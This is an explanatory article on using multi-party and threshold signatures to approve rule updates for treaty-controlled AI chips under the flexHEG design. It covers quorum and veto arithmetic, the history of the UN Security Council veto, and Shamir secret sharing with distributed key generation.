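# Threshold signatures for approving AI chip rules among rival states

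## Why updateable AI chips raise the question of who signs

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A leading model needs many thousands of them and very few firms can make them, so people who want an international agreement on AI often propose applying it to the chips. Some would send inspectors to count them. Others would have the chips themselves enforce the agreement. Each chip would carry a ruleset, meaning machine-readable rules about which computations it may run, and would block any computation the rules forbid.

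Rules for AI chips go out of date, and on a modern device whoever holds a particular cryptographic key can replace them. Choosing who holds that key is an administrative matter within one company, but between rival states it comes close to deciding who controls the chips, because a party that can rewrite the rules can also free its own chips from them or shut down everyone else's. One proposed answer is a signing quorum, in which a chip accepts a new ruleset only after an agreed number of treaty parties have signed it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple, sets out the fullest design for such chips, called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. No treaty system of this kind is in operation.

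### How a device recognises genuine firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that runs directly on hardware. Suppose a manufacturer finds a flaw in a network card's firmware and publishes a corrected file. The file reaches customers through servers and people the manufacturer doesn't control, so someone could replace it with a doctored version along the way. The card therefore needs a built-in way to distinguish the real file from a doctored one.

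The usual method starts with a hash function, which computes a short, fixed-length string from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The hash can therefore stand in for the whole file.

The manufacturer also generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret but can share the public key with anyone, since computing the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. To sign the update, the manufacturer computes the file's hash h and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, s = Sign(private key, h). It publishes s with the file. The card computes h again from the file it received and runs Verify(public key, h, s), which succeeds only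 if the holder of the matching private key signed that same hash. If anyone altered the file on the way, the hash is different and the check fails.

All of this depends on the card having the right public key. An attacker who replaced it with their own could make the card accept anything they signed. So during production, the manufacturer stores the public key, or a hash of it, in chip memory that nobody can rewrite. Secure boot relies on this stored key. Each time the card starts, a small unchangeable program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run, that piece checks the next, and so on.

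A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this file. It doesn't show that the file is safe, or that the manufacturer's management knew about it. A thief with the key can produce equally valid signatures, and so can a company under pressure from its government. An attacker with physical access to the chip may also be able to bypass the signature check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a jolt of voltage at the instant of the check can make a chip without protection against this run unauthorised firmware.

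AI chips with secure boot already work like the network card, so changing their firmware would probably take substantial help from the companies that design them. If a treaty kept this arrangement, the chip designer would control the rules for every state's chips, and the designer's home government could gain control of those rules through the company.

### Why the rules can't stay fixed

A treaty could avoid the question of who signs updates by burning a permanent limit into the chips, but the limits that people know how to write go out of date. A common candidate is a cap on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a single model, because that number roughly tracks how capable the model is. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers halve the operations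 needed to reach a given level of ability every year. After three years, a cap of 10^26 operations would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 when the treaty took effect.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. One of their examples is a training cap, which they say is a stand-in because the field doesn't understand AI safety well enough to write the rule one would want. The main difficulties they list include more efficient algorithms and training runs spread over many smaller sites. They also say a later agreement may have to cover what happens after the initial training run, including the everyday running of finished models. A chip that could only ever count training operations would be little help in checking compliance with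 those later rules.

A ruleset is also a program, and programs have bugs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that the parties would have to patch it just to keep enforcing the spirit of their existing agreement. Bugs are also a reason against making even part of the rules permanent, because a security hole in a permanent rule could be closed only if the chips' owners cooperated.

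Updateable rules solve this, but states that accept them can't know in advance what the rules will be, as they would with a fixed limit. They have agreed to a procedure for changing the rules, so what their chips will do in five years depends on who can sign the changes.

### What flexHEG would add to a chip

Dalrymple had the original idea. The four authors published an interim report in August 2024 and a three-part study, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, in April 2025. The design adds a secure enclosure and a guarantee processor to an AI chip. The enclosure is a physical shell that wipes the secret keys inside when it detects tampering. Optionally, it also blows microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again. The guarantee processor is a small separate computer, ideally with an open design that any party can inspect, that sits between the AI chip and the outside world.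 It can observe the data and instructions going in and out, sign statements about what the chip has done, and, if configured to, stop the chip.

To enforce the training cap, for example, guarantee processors have to combine counts from many chips, since a large run is spread over thousands of them and each performs only a small part. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method in which each guarantee processor keeps a log of operations, with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and attaches it to all the data it sends on. The receiving guarantee processor adds any entries it lacks and, where both logs have a figure for the same chip, keeps the higher one. A single running total would count some operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the first chip would add the returned total of 3,000 to its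 own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. For a million chips the log comes to about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that such chips exchange anyway. When the count reaches the cap, the guarantee processor halts the run.

The cap is a number in a file, and the guarantee processor applies whatever number the current file contains. To replace that file, flexHEG uses the network card's procedure with one change. The device holds public keys belonging to several parties, its approvers, and accepts a policy update (a new ruleset or new firmware) only when enough of them have signed. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the guarantee processor hashes the new firmware with SHA-256 and goes through the accompanying signatures. It skips any from an unknown signer or a signer it has already counted, and accepts the update once it reaches the required number. This is an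 m-of-n quorum, which the flexHEG papers write as k of n.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

Some agreements built on such hardware would give the approvers no real power. Aarne and Petrie distinguish verification-based agreements, in which chips only report, from ruleset-based agreements, in which chips enforce rules.

Under a verification-based agreement, the guarantee processor signs a certificate, for instance that a particular model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, and the chip's owner passes it to the other parties. If the certificate is missing or reveals a breach, the chip keeps running and the other parties respond with the ordinary tools of statecraft, probably including ending their own compliance.

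Who signs updates matters much less here. Each certificate identifies the version of the guarantee software that produced it, so Petrie and Aarne conclude that updates can be voluntary. An owner who stays on an old version produces old-version certificates, and other governments decide whether to accept them. Withholding a signature therefore doesn't stop anyone's chips. If one state signed software that issued false certificates, the others could examine the code and, if they noticed the problem, reject its certificates.

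A ruleset-based agreement doesn't allow for that later judgement. The chip runs or blocks a computation according to the file it holds, and a state that objects to the file can't overrule it on its own machines. Updates can't be voluntary, because owners who disliked a new restriction wouldn't install it. The design therefore needs some way to force installation, such as rules that expire. For practical purposes, the signing procedure then becomes the agreement, because whatever enough approvers sign binds everyone's chips, even without the other approvers' consent.

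States might still want this arrangement because it would last. No party could leave overnight, which would give countries that are behind in AI some assurance that they will keep a say in how others use it. A state with its own chip factories could leave by going back to chips without flexHEG, but only gradually, so the others would have time to react.

Even so, Aarne and Petrie think verification-based agreements would probably be more stable, because they give a defector less of a head start. If chips only report, the other side can drop its own restraint on the day it detects the breach. But when chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to disable them pulls ahead while its rivals are still working out how to unlock their own hardware. They consider one exception, a breach so quick and decisive, perhaps over in hours, that any response would come too late, but in 2025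 they didn't find that plausible.

They use a simple model of two blocs to support the general claim that agreements can hold. Both blocs stay in if they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, value winning that race about 1.5 times as highly as the present balance of power, and expect the first defector to win at most 75% of the time. If the present balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0, a defector can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. That is roughly what it would get by staying in, so at those values the agreement holds only if the parties regard catastrophe as clearly worse than losing. The signing quorum is therefore decisive in the kind of agreement that its designers consider harder to keep stable.

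### When the signers are the likely attackers

With the network card, the signer is trusted and the attackers are outsiders. Under a treaty, the states that hold the signing keys also own the chips, or govern the companies that do, and they have the most to gain from cheating.

Petrie and Aarne compare the threat from a company with the threat from a state. A company under domestic regulation will cheat only if it can do so secretly, which limits it to a few trusted employees and tricks it can explain away. A state could put hundreds of specialists on a covert effort. If it decided to break the treaty openly, it could assign thousands of people to find flaws to exploit across its whole stock of chips. It may also have helped design or manufacture the hardware, with the chance to plant a weakness nobody else would spot. Some attackers might prefer to leave their own restrictions alone and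 use the same mechanism to damage a rival's chips, either by shutting them down or by introducing small, unpredictable errors, much as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian centrifuges.

For the signing procedure this comes down to three failures:

- Rules loosened without consent. Some of the parties sign an update that lifts a restriction and install it on their own chips, while the rest believe that the old rules still hold everywhere.
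- Rules tightened, or chips disabled, without consent. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or model which mainly one state uses.
- Needed updates blocked. A party withholds its signature from a repair, or from a new restriction, that the others need.

The most worrying scenario that Aarne and Petrie describe depends on blocking. A state discovers a flaw that lets it free its own chips from the rules in bulk, then refuses to sign any further change to the rules. It is now the only party that the rules don't bind, and it can keep things that way. Aarne and Petrie accept that this possibility alone could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many of the states that matter most.

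If one manufacturer holds the only key, it can cause all three failures alone. Requiring more signatures makes loosening and tightening harder, because more parties have to collude or have their keys stolen, but it makes blocking easier, because fewer parties need to refuse.

A quorum also cannot stop attacks that bypass the signing process. Of the six types of attack that Petrie and Aarne list, only one targets that process, by attacking the infrastructure that authorises devices (stealing its keys, for example). An attacker needs no signature to exploit a firmware bug, find a loophole in the wording of a rule, tamper with the hardware, use a hidden backdoor or secretly link two clusters that were supposed to be separate.

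### Where things stand in late 2026

Several of the technical pieces exist. Signed firmware and secure boot are established technology, and Nvidia's AI chips offer confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware encrypts data and provides evidence of which software is loaded on it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server and was not claimed to withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They also mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, but this is far from an enclosure that could withstand an attack by a state.

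Their timetable deserves some scepticism. They want flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counted from when a manufacturer starts work. The 2027 goal therefore depends on adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware, and the firmware option is less secure. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one add-on version in under two years. They also judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research first, and that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often substitute for those methods in the meantime.

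The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that aims to stop smuggling to China, is the closest thing to a legal mandate for controls on AI chips. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion of exported chips, to be in place within a year of enactment. Periodic on-site audits could qualify. Negotiators are considering the bill for the annual defence act, whose final text Congress expects to release in December. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own representatives told him they could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).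 The bill would help the US police its own exports, so it would not need another government's signature.

The United States and China have stepped up their diplomacy on AI, but on much more basic matters than shared control of hardware. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up the channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Bessent said the dialogue would also include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

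After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. None of the reported terms would let either country verify what the other's chips are doing, let alone co-sign the chips' rules. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* that Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the same trip, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

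## How many parties must sign, and who can block

Under an m-of-n quorum, any m of the n approvers can change the rules on every chip. An update fails if fewer than m approvers sign, so the smallest blocking coalition, meaning a group that can stop an update by withholding signatures, has n − m + 1 members. With n fixed, each extra required signature means that passing a bad update takes one more approver and blocking a good one takes one fewer.

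| Quorum | Signatures that pass an update | Refusals that block it | Chance of passing if each approver independently agrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 91.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 59.0% |

The passing and blocking numbers always add up to n + 1, which is 6 here, so with a fixed set of approvers, raising one lowers the other. The passing number also determines how well the scheme withstands stolen and lost keys. Under 4-of-5, a forger has to steal four keys, and the parties can lose one key and still issue updates. Under 5-of-5, losing a single key stops all updates.

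Requiring more than half of the approvers to sign also prevents two groups with no members in common from passing contradictory rules, since any two groups of m out of n approvers share at least 2m − n members. Under 3-of-5, the overlap may be only one state, which could let both rules pass by signing both.

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper on splitting a cryptographic key among several holders, describes how the numbers can be set so that any large enough majority can act and any large enough minority can block. Shamir thought such schemes ideal for mutually suspicious people who have to cooperate, but warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse the group. For five holders, the paper suggests requiring three, so the key can still be recovered if any two pieces are lost and stays secret if any two are stolen. That suits a company worried about theft and fire, but a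 treaty among five rival states also has to guard against the risk that three of them may agree to act against the other two.

### Rivals don't refuse independently

Each percentage in the table is the sum of the probabilities of the ways an update can pass. Under 5-of-5, all five approvers must agree, which has probability 0.9^5, or 59.0%. Under 4-of-5, the update also passes if exactly one approver refuses. Each of the five has a 0.9^4 × 0.1 chance of being the only one to refuse, which adds 32.8 percentage points in total. Under 3-of-5, the update also passes if exactly two refuse, and the ten possible pairs add another 7.3 points.

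These differences build up because a treaty would need many updates. If the parties vote on an update every quarter, the chance that all four pass in a year is 97% under 3-of-5, 71% under 4-of-5 and 12% under 5-of-5. Unanimity also gets harder as more parties join. If ten approvers each agree 90% of the time, the chance that all ten approve a given update is 35%.

All these figures were calculated as if each party's refusal were independent of the others', which is unrealistic among rivals. In the UN Security Council, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the organisation Security Council Report, notes that China cast 15 vetoes between 2007 and the end of 2025, all alongside Russia. The two countries vetoed together again in September 2026, when 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to keep a panel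 of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

Suppose each of the five approvers still approves an update 90% of the time, but two of them always vote alike while the other three decide independently. Under 4-of-5, the pair blocks an update whenever it refuses, so the chance that an update passes falls from 91.9% to 87.5%. Under 3-of-5, it falls from 99.1% to 97.2%. Under 5-of-5, it rises from 59.0% to 65.6% because the update needs four separate decisions instead of five. In practice, aligned states don't always vote alike, and China has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone.

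There is no steady rate of agreement to put into the formula either. Security Council Report counts 10 draft resolutions stopped by vetoes in the 1990s and 37 between 2015 and 2024, under the same voting rules. Both counts leave out proposals that nobody put to a vote because a veto looked certain. A party whose signature is required may also refuse an update it has no real objection to, hoping to win something else.

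### Unequal votes

Aarne and Petrie consider a treaty that would give the major powers extra votes instead of a formal veto. They add that even some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

If parties hold different numbers of votes, the blocking formula still works with n and m counting votes instead of parties. Suppose A and B have three votes each, C has two, and D and E have one each, and an update needs eight of the ten votes to pass. Blocking it then takes 10 − 8 + 1 = 3 votes. A and B can each block alone. C can't, because the others have eight votes, but it can block with either D or E. D and E have only two votes together, so they can't block without another party. Passing an update requires A, B and either C or both D and E.

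A small change in the threshold can shift a lot of power. If an update needs only seven votes, blocking takes four, so A and B both lose their vetoes. If it needs nine, blocking takes two, so C has a veto as strong as A's despite having fewer votes.

Aarne and Petrie understate this number by one. In the appendix to their paper on international uses of flexHEG, they write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules by itself, where k is their letter for m. The correct minimum is n − k + 1. In the example above, their formula gives two votes, but C has two votes and no veto. Under unanimity, the formula would give a veto to a state with no votes. The error doesn't undermine the rest of their argument, but if a state bargained for n − k votes, the others could still overrule it.

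If some states have more votes than others, a treaty would have to keep each state's votes below m, the number needed to sign, or a single state could change the rules for everyone. Shamir describes a company where it takes three pieces of a key to sign a cheque. Executives hold one piece each, vice-presidents two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A treaty might also split a state's votes among several independent representatives, although Aarne and Petrie expect governments would make their representatives vote together.

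### Requiring signatures from each camp

With weighted votes, extra support from one side of a rivalry can make up for missing support from the other. A compartmented quorum prevents this by dividing the signers into groups and requiring a set number of signatures from each. The idea comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons for the US government. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) starts from the military rule that no one person may have sole control of a nuclear weapon. It then describes a hypothetical treaty that allows some action only if two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American team agree. If only one American agrees, the action is blocked even if the whole Russian team supports it.

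No system of weighted votes can reproduce that rule. Suppose each team has three members, R1 to R3 and U1 to U3. The groups R1, R2, U1, U2 and R1, R3, U1, U3 should both succeed, since each has two members from each country. Swapping U2 from the first group with R3 from the second leaves each group with three members from one country and one from the other, so both should fail. But the swap doesn't change the groups' combined vote total, so if both had enough votes before, at least one still does and would wrongly succeed.

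Simmons's treaty examples are hypothetical, but *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* lists the multinational control of actions covered by treaties as one of three main areas where the need for more elaborate control schemes had arisen, along with military command and banking. Such an action might be the subject of the treaty or a step in verifying compliance. Each country could decide how many members of its own team had to agree before it consented. For Simmons, the important point was that no country could substitute for another.

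*Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (Simmons, 1991) describes a treaty between the United States and three allies. The United States wants a veto, and the allies want a guarantee that nothing happens unless at least two of them agree. Weighted votes can meet both demands if the United States has two votes, each ally has one, and any action requires four of the five. The paper lists 20 kinds of rule for four parties, and only four are plain m-of-n quorums.

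Simmons was mostly concerned with secrets that participants reconstruct together, such as a code that enables a weapon. AI chips would check signatures instead, but a treaty could use the same rules about who has to agree. If there are two rival camps of three states each, a plain 4-of-6 quorum lets one camp pass any update with one defector from the other. Requiring two of the three states in each camp also takes at least four signatures, but one defector would no longer be enough. If each state independently agrees 90% of the time, an update passes 94.5% of the time under the camp rule and 98.4% under the plain one, which seems a modest difference. In practice each camp may act as a unit, and the rule would then amount to two parties with a veto each. The treaty would also have to assign every state to a camp, which would be awkward for countries trying to stay on good terms with both.

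Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, asked how parties could share control of a secret when there was nobody they all trusted to set up the scheme, which they thought was close to normal in international dealings. Their method starts by requiring everyone to agree. In the simplest case, two people each secretly enter a random number into a lock, which adds the numbers digit by digit without carrying. If one enters 3815 and the other 9472, the combination is 2287, and neither can work it out alone. With more people, each participant keeps a veto unless they choose to divide their own number among others they trust, who can then jointly act in their place.

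The same paper points out that under a 2-of-3 quorum, each person has to trust the other two to act together only when they should. By the same reasoning, a state that joins a 4-of-5 treaty has to accept anything the other four agree on, and under 3-of-5 it has to accept anything that any three of the others agree on.

### The case for giving every major power a veto

Few major powers are likely to accept being outvoted on rules that control their own AI chips. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate module that checks an AI system's commands against signed rules. It suggests that any M of N authorised people could sign the rules, and compares this to a parliamentary majority. But rival states haven't accepted that a majority can bind them, as a country's political parties generally have.

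In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs would approve changes to the rules, and every member would have to sign each one. The main advantage is protection from collusion. Without a veto, a state couldn't stop the others from passing rules aimed at its chips, perhaps because of a political dispute or to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie know of no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral, so a state's best defence is being able to refuse them. They also argue that unanimity ties the rules to an international consensus about risk, since one group can't use them to pursue its own political aims.

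Major states would probably hold out for something equivalent to a veto, even if the treaty formally used a supermajority. The founding of the UN supports this. Any member of the League of Nations Council could block a decision, and the result was gridlock. In 1945 the UN's founders kept the veto but gave it only to the five permanent members of the Security Council. Security Council Report describes this as the condition for creating the UN at all. The great powers argued that nobody could expect them to take on obligations because of a decision they hadn't agreed to. When smaller countries objected, US delegate Senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy of the draft.

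Aarne and Petrie also mention a more ambitious argument for vetoes. If advanced AI could threaten everyone's survival, perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major stakeholders. In that case, it might be a good thing that a veto can become the power to halt the whole industry when rules expire. But the argument depends on states using their vetoes out of concern about AI and not as leverage in unrelated disputes, which is a lot to expect.

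### What vetoes cost

Under unanimity, a new restriction has to wait for the approver who tolerates the most risk. Suppose five approvers would accept a restriction once they think the chance of a disaster without it has reached 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% respectively. If their estimates rise together as evidence accumulates, a 3-of-5 quorum adopts the restriction at 5%, a 4-of-5 quorum at 10% and a 5-of-5 quorum only at 20%. Aarne and Petrie point out that adding approvers tends to lengthen this wait, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very tolerant of risk. Larger groups also take longer to agree, which is a problem when AI is developing quickly.

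Their point about risk applies only to new restrictions, though. If someone proposes lifting a restriction, the most cautious approver can refuse. Unanimity favours the rules already in force, at least until they expire, so the starting rules matter a great deal. Aarne and Petrie discuss one possible strict start, in which governments might respond to a serious AI incident by banning all computations above a moderate size, then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. If every approver had a veto, each exception would need the most worried government's signature.

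Another drawback is that countries that aren't approvers would have less reason to cooperate, since they would have to live under rules they couldn't change or stop. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc and act as one approver. The bloc would then need its own quorum. If it has 20 members and 11 must agree before it signs, any 10 can withhold its signature. If 14 must agree, any 7 can. Since the treaty requires every approver to sign, those 7 countries could stop an update that all the great powers wanted. The great powers would presumably press for a low threshold inside the bloc during the negotiations.

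Letting a large majority overrule a single state could also stop one country from using AI to gain too much power. Aarne and Petrie think governments might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which country would be overruled. But the United States and China already know they are the most likely to be overruled, so this argument probably won't persuade the two governments whose agreement matters most.

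The UN Security Council has had vetoes for 80 years. Except on procedural matters, a resolution needs nine votes out of 15, with no permanent member voting against it. Until 1965 it needed seven out of 11, according to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015). By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals. They all have the same right to veto but have used it very unequally. The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) attributes 156 vetoes to the Soviet Union or Russia, 94 to the United States, 30 to the United Kingdom, 22 to China and 18 to France. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since 1990.

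On 30 October 2026 two proposals on Western Sahara failed in the UN Security Council, one because of a veto and the other for lack of votes. The United States proposed replacing the UN's peacekeeping mission there with a political one. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed it, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). Russia then proposed extending the existing mission for a year and got only three votes, with 11 abstentions, so the United States didn't need its veto. The mission's mandate ran out the next day. Both drafts would have kept the peacekeepers beyond that date, the American one until the end of April and the Russian one until the following October, according to Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). A treaty's chip rules could expire in the same way if every party wanted some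 extension but none could get enough signatures for its own version.

A rule that all approvers must sign is stricter than the Security Council's voting rule in one respect. A permanent member can abstain on a resolution it dislikes but doesn't want to block, and the resolution can still pass. A chip only counts signatures, so abstaining has the same effect as refusing to sign. A government that wanted to let an update through without endorsing it would have to sign and explain its position publicly.

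### Lower quorums for smaller changes

The parties can set different quorums for different decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number in a settings file, as long as the new value stays within an agreed range. The UN Security Council similarly exempts procedural matters from the veto.

If the treaty caps the training of a single model at 10^26 operations, it might let any three of five approvers move the cap anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 but require all five to change the range or the program that counts operations. The guarantee processor can enforce this division by itself because checking whether a number lies in a range is easy. Broader limits on future rules are much harder to write. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define, precisely enough for a machine, when a ruleset favours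 or disadvantages a particular state.

A state considering such an arrangement should look at both ends of the range. If its companies train models with 5 × 10^25 operations, three rivals could stop them by lowering the cap to 10^25, and its veto over the program wouldn't prevent this. A narrow range limits that danger, but the parties will have to return to the full quorum sooner as training methods improve.

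Petrie and Aarne's design also allows different approvers or other conditions for different kinds of update. The treaty could therefore require three signatures to lower the cap and five to raise it. Three cautious states could then tighten the rule without waiting for the least worried ones, but this would give those three some of the power over rivals that vetoes are meant to take away.

Security repairs are harder to fit into this scheme. A firmware repair is a new program, and a guarantee processor cannot reliably tell whether that program only fixes a vulnerability or also changes what the chip allows. If repairs needed fewer signatures, a group of states could present a new restriction as a repair. It is safer to treat every new program as a whole-system update, but a single state with a veto can then block a repair that all the others need.

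## Separate signatures, split keys and threshold signatures

A quorum rule sets how many approvers must agree, but a chip can't watch governments agree. It can only check a file and whatever numbers arrive with it. There are three main ways to give it something to check:

- Separate signatures. Each approver signs the file with its own private key, and the chip counts the valid signatures.
- A reassembled key. The approvers hold pieces of a single private key, known as key shares. When enough of them agree, they bring their shares together, rebuild the key and sign with it.
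- A threshold signature. The approvers hold shares of a single key but compute the signature jointly, so the key never exists in one place.

With a reassembled key or a threshold signature, the chip receives one ordinary signature and checks it against one public key. The flexHEG design uses separate signatures instead.

### Counting separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne's procedure has four inputs: the new firmware, a list of signatures, each labelled with its signer's name, a table of the approvers' public keys, and the number of signatures required. The firmware and the signatures come from outside the chip, so they are untrusted. The table and the required number have to be stored in protected memory, like the network card's public key.

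Suppose there are five approvers, A to E, and four must sign. A file arrives with seven signatures. The guarantee processor computes the file's hash and finds that the first signature, from A, is valid, so it adds A to its list of valid signers. It skips the second, which is also from A, and the third, from F, who isn't in the table. The fourth has B's name on it, but B signed an earlier draft with a different hash, so the check fails. Valid signatures from C, D and E then bring the total to four, and the chip accepts the file. Without E's signature, there would have been only three valid signers, and the chip would have rejected the file.

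B's invalid signature did no harm, and B could still send a valid one later. No approver can spoil another's signature, and the approvers can all sign on different days.

The procedure detects duplicates by the signer's name, so if the table listed one public key under two names, the owner of that key would count twice. Before the chips leave the factory, the parties would have to check that all the keys are different and that each belongs to the right government. Approvals also don't expire unless the signed file includes an expiry date. If three approvers signed a proposal last year and have since changed their minds, a fourth could still complete the quorum today.

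Because the chip can identify each signer, it can apply more complicated rules than a simple count. To require two signatures from each of two rival camps, the program only has to count each camp's signatures separately. Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to replace the table of signers or the counting logic itself. Such an update presumably needs the highest quorum in the treaty, since it could rewrite all the others.

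None of this takes unusual hardware. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents an open-source bootloader (the small program that checks a device's firmware before starting it) that counts signatures on a cheap general-purpose microcontroller. Asked what would prevent approved firmware from overwriting the bootloader and its keys, Tolkachev replied that nothing could fully prevent it on that microcontroller. The scheme assumed that the key holders were on the same side, which rival states couldn't assume. Four of five states could sign an update with a hidden function that deletes the fifth from the key table, so an AI chip would need hardware that lets only the update program write to the memory holding that table.

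Separate signatures take up more space than a single one, but the difference is trivial for a few states. With Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, a public key is 32 bytes and a signature is 64 bytes. Five keys and four signatures take up 416 bytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a firmware file.

Space matters far more in cryptocurrencies, where users pay to record every byte of a transaction. Ruffing, Jin and Nick's *ROAST* describes Liquid, a Bitcoin-based payment network whose joint wallet needs signatures from 11 of 15 operators. Each payment from the wallet has to include all 15 public keys and 11 signatures, which makes fees high. Much of the recent interest in threshold signatures comes from cryptocurrencies, where saving space is one of their main benefits, but that saving is worth very little on an AI chip.

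### Splitting a key and rebuilding it

Shamir's 1979 method for splitting a key relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. To split a secret so that any two of three people can recover it, a dealer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person one point on the line. To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola, and to require m people, a polynomial of degree m − 1.

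In a small example, the secret is 7 and the dealer picks a slope of 3, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. Party 1 gets f(1) = 10, party 2 gets 2 (the remainder of f(2) = 13), and party 3 gets 5 (the remainder of f(3) = 16).

To recover the secret, two parties multiply each of their shares by a weight and add the results. The weights, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which parties take part. For parties 1 and 3, party 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which has a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Party 1's weight is therefore 3 × 6 = 18, which reduces to 7. Party 3's weight is 1/(1 − 3), which reduces to 5. Their shares are 10 and 5, so the sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which reduces to the secret, 7.

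One share reveals nothing about the secret. Party 1 knows that the line passes through (1, 10), but each of the 11 possible secrets corresponds to exactly one line through that point, and all 11 are equally likely.

This protects a stored key well against theft and loss, and a 2008 proposal would have split the key for the internet's DNS root, the top of the domain name system. But to sign anything, somebody has to type the shares into a machine, and for that moment whoever controls the machine has the whole key. If they keep a copy, they can sign any ruleset from then on, and a chip can't distinguish their signatures from the quorum's. Rival states would have to trust the machine, the building and everyone in the room at every signing. They would also have to trust the dealer, who knew the secret from the start.

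### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer by having every party act as one. Each party draws its own random line and sends each of the others a point on it. Each party then adds up the points it holds. The totals lie on the sum of all the lines, which no party has seen.

Suppose party 1 draws 4 + x, party 2 draws 1 + 5x and party 3 draws 2 + 8x. The sum is 7 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 11, the same line as before. Party 2 receives 6 from party 1 and 7 from party 3. Its own line gives 11, which is 0 modulo 11. The total is 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so party 2 has the right share although nobody calculated the 7 in 7 + 3x.

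The parties still need a public key. For a private key x, the public key is g^x, where g is a fixed number. In the example g is 2, and the arithmetic is now modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. Each party publishes 2 raised to the constant in its line, so party 1 publishes 2^4 = 16, party 2 publishes 2^1 = 2 and party 3 publishes 2^2 = 4. Multiplying these gives the public key, 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. Anyone could find the 7 here by trying all 11 possibilities, but with numbers about 250 bits long, the search is infeasible on today's computers.

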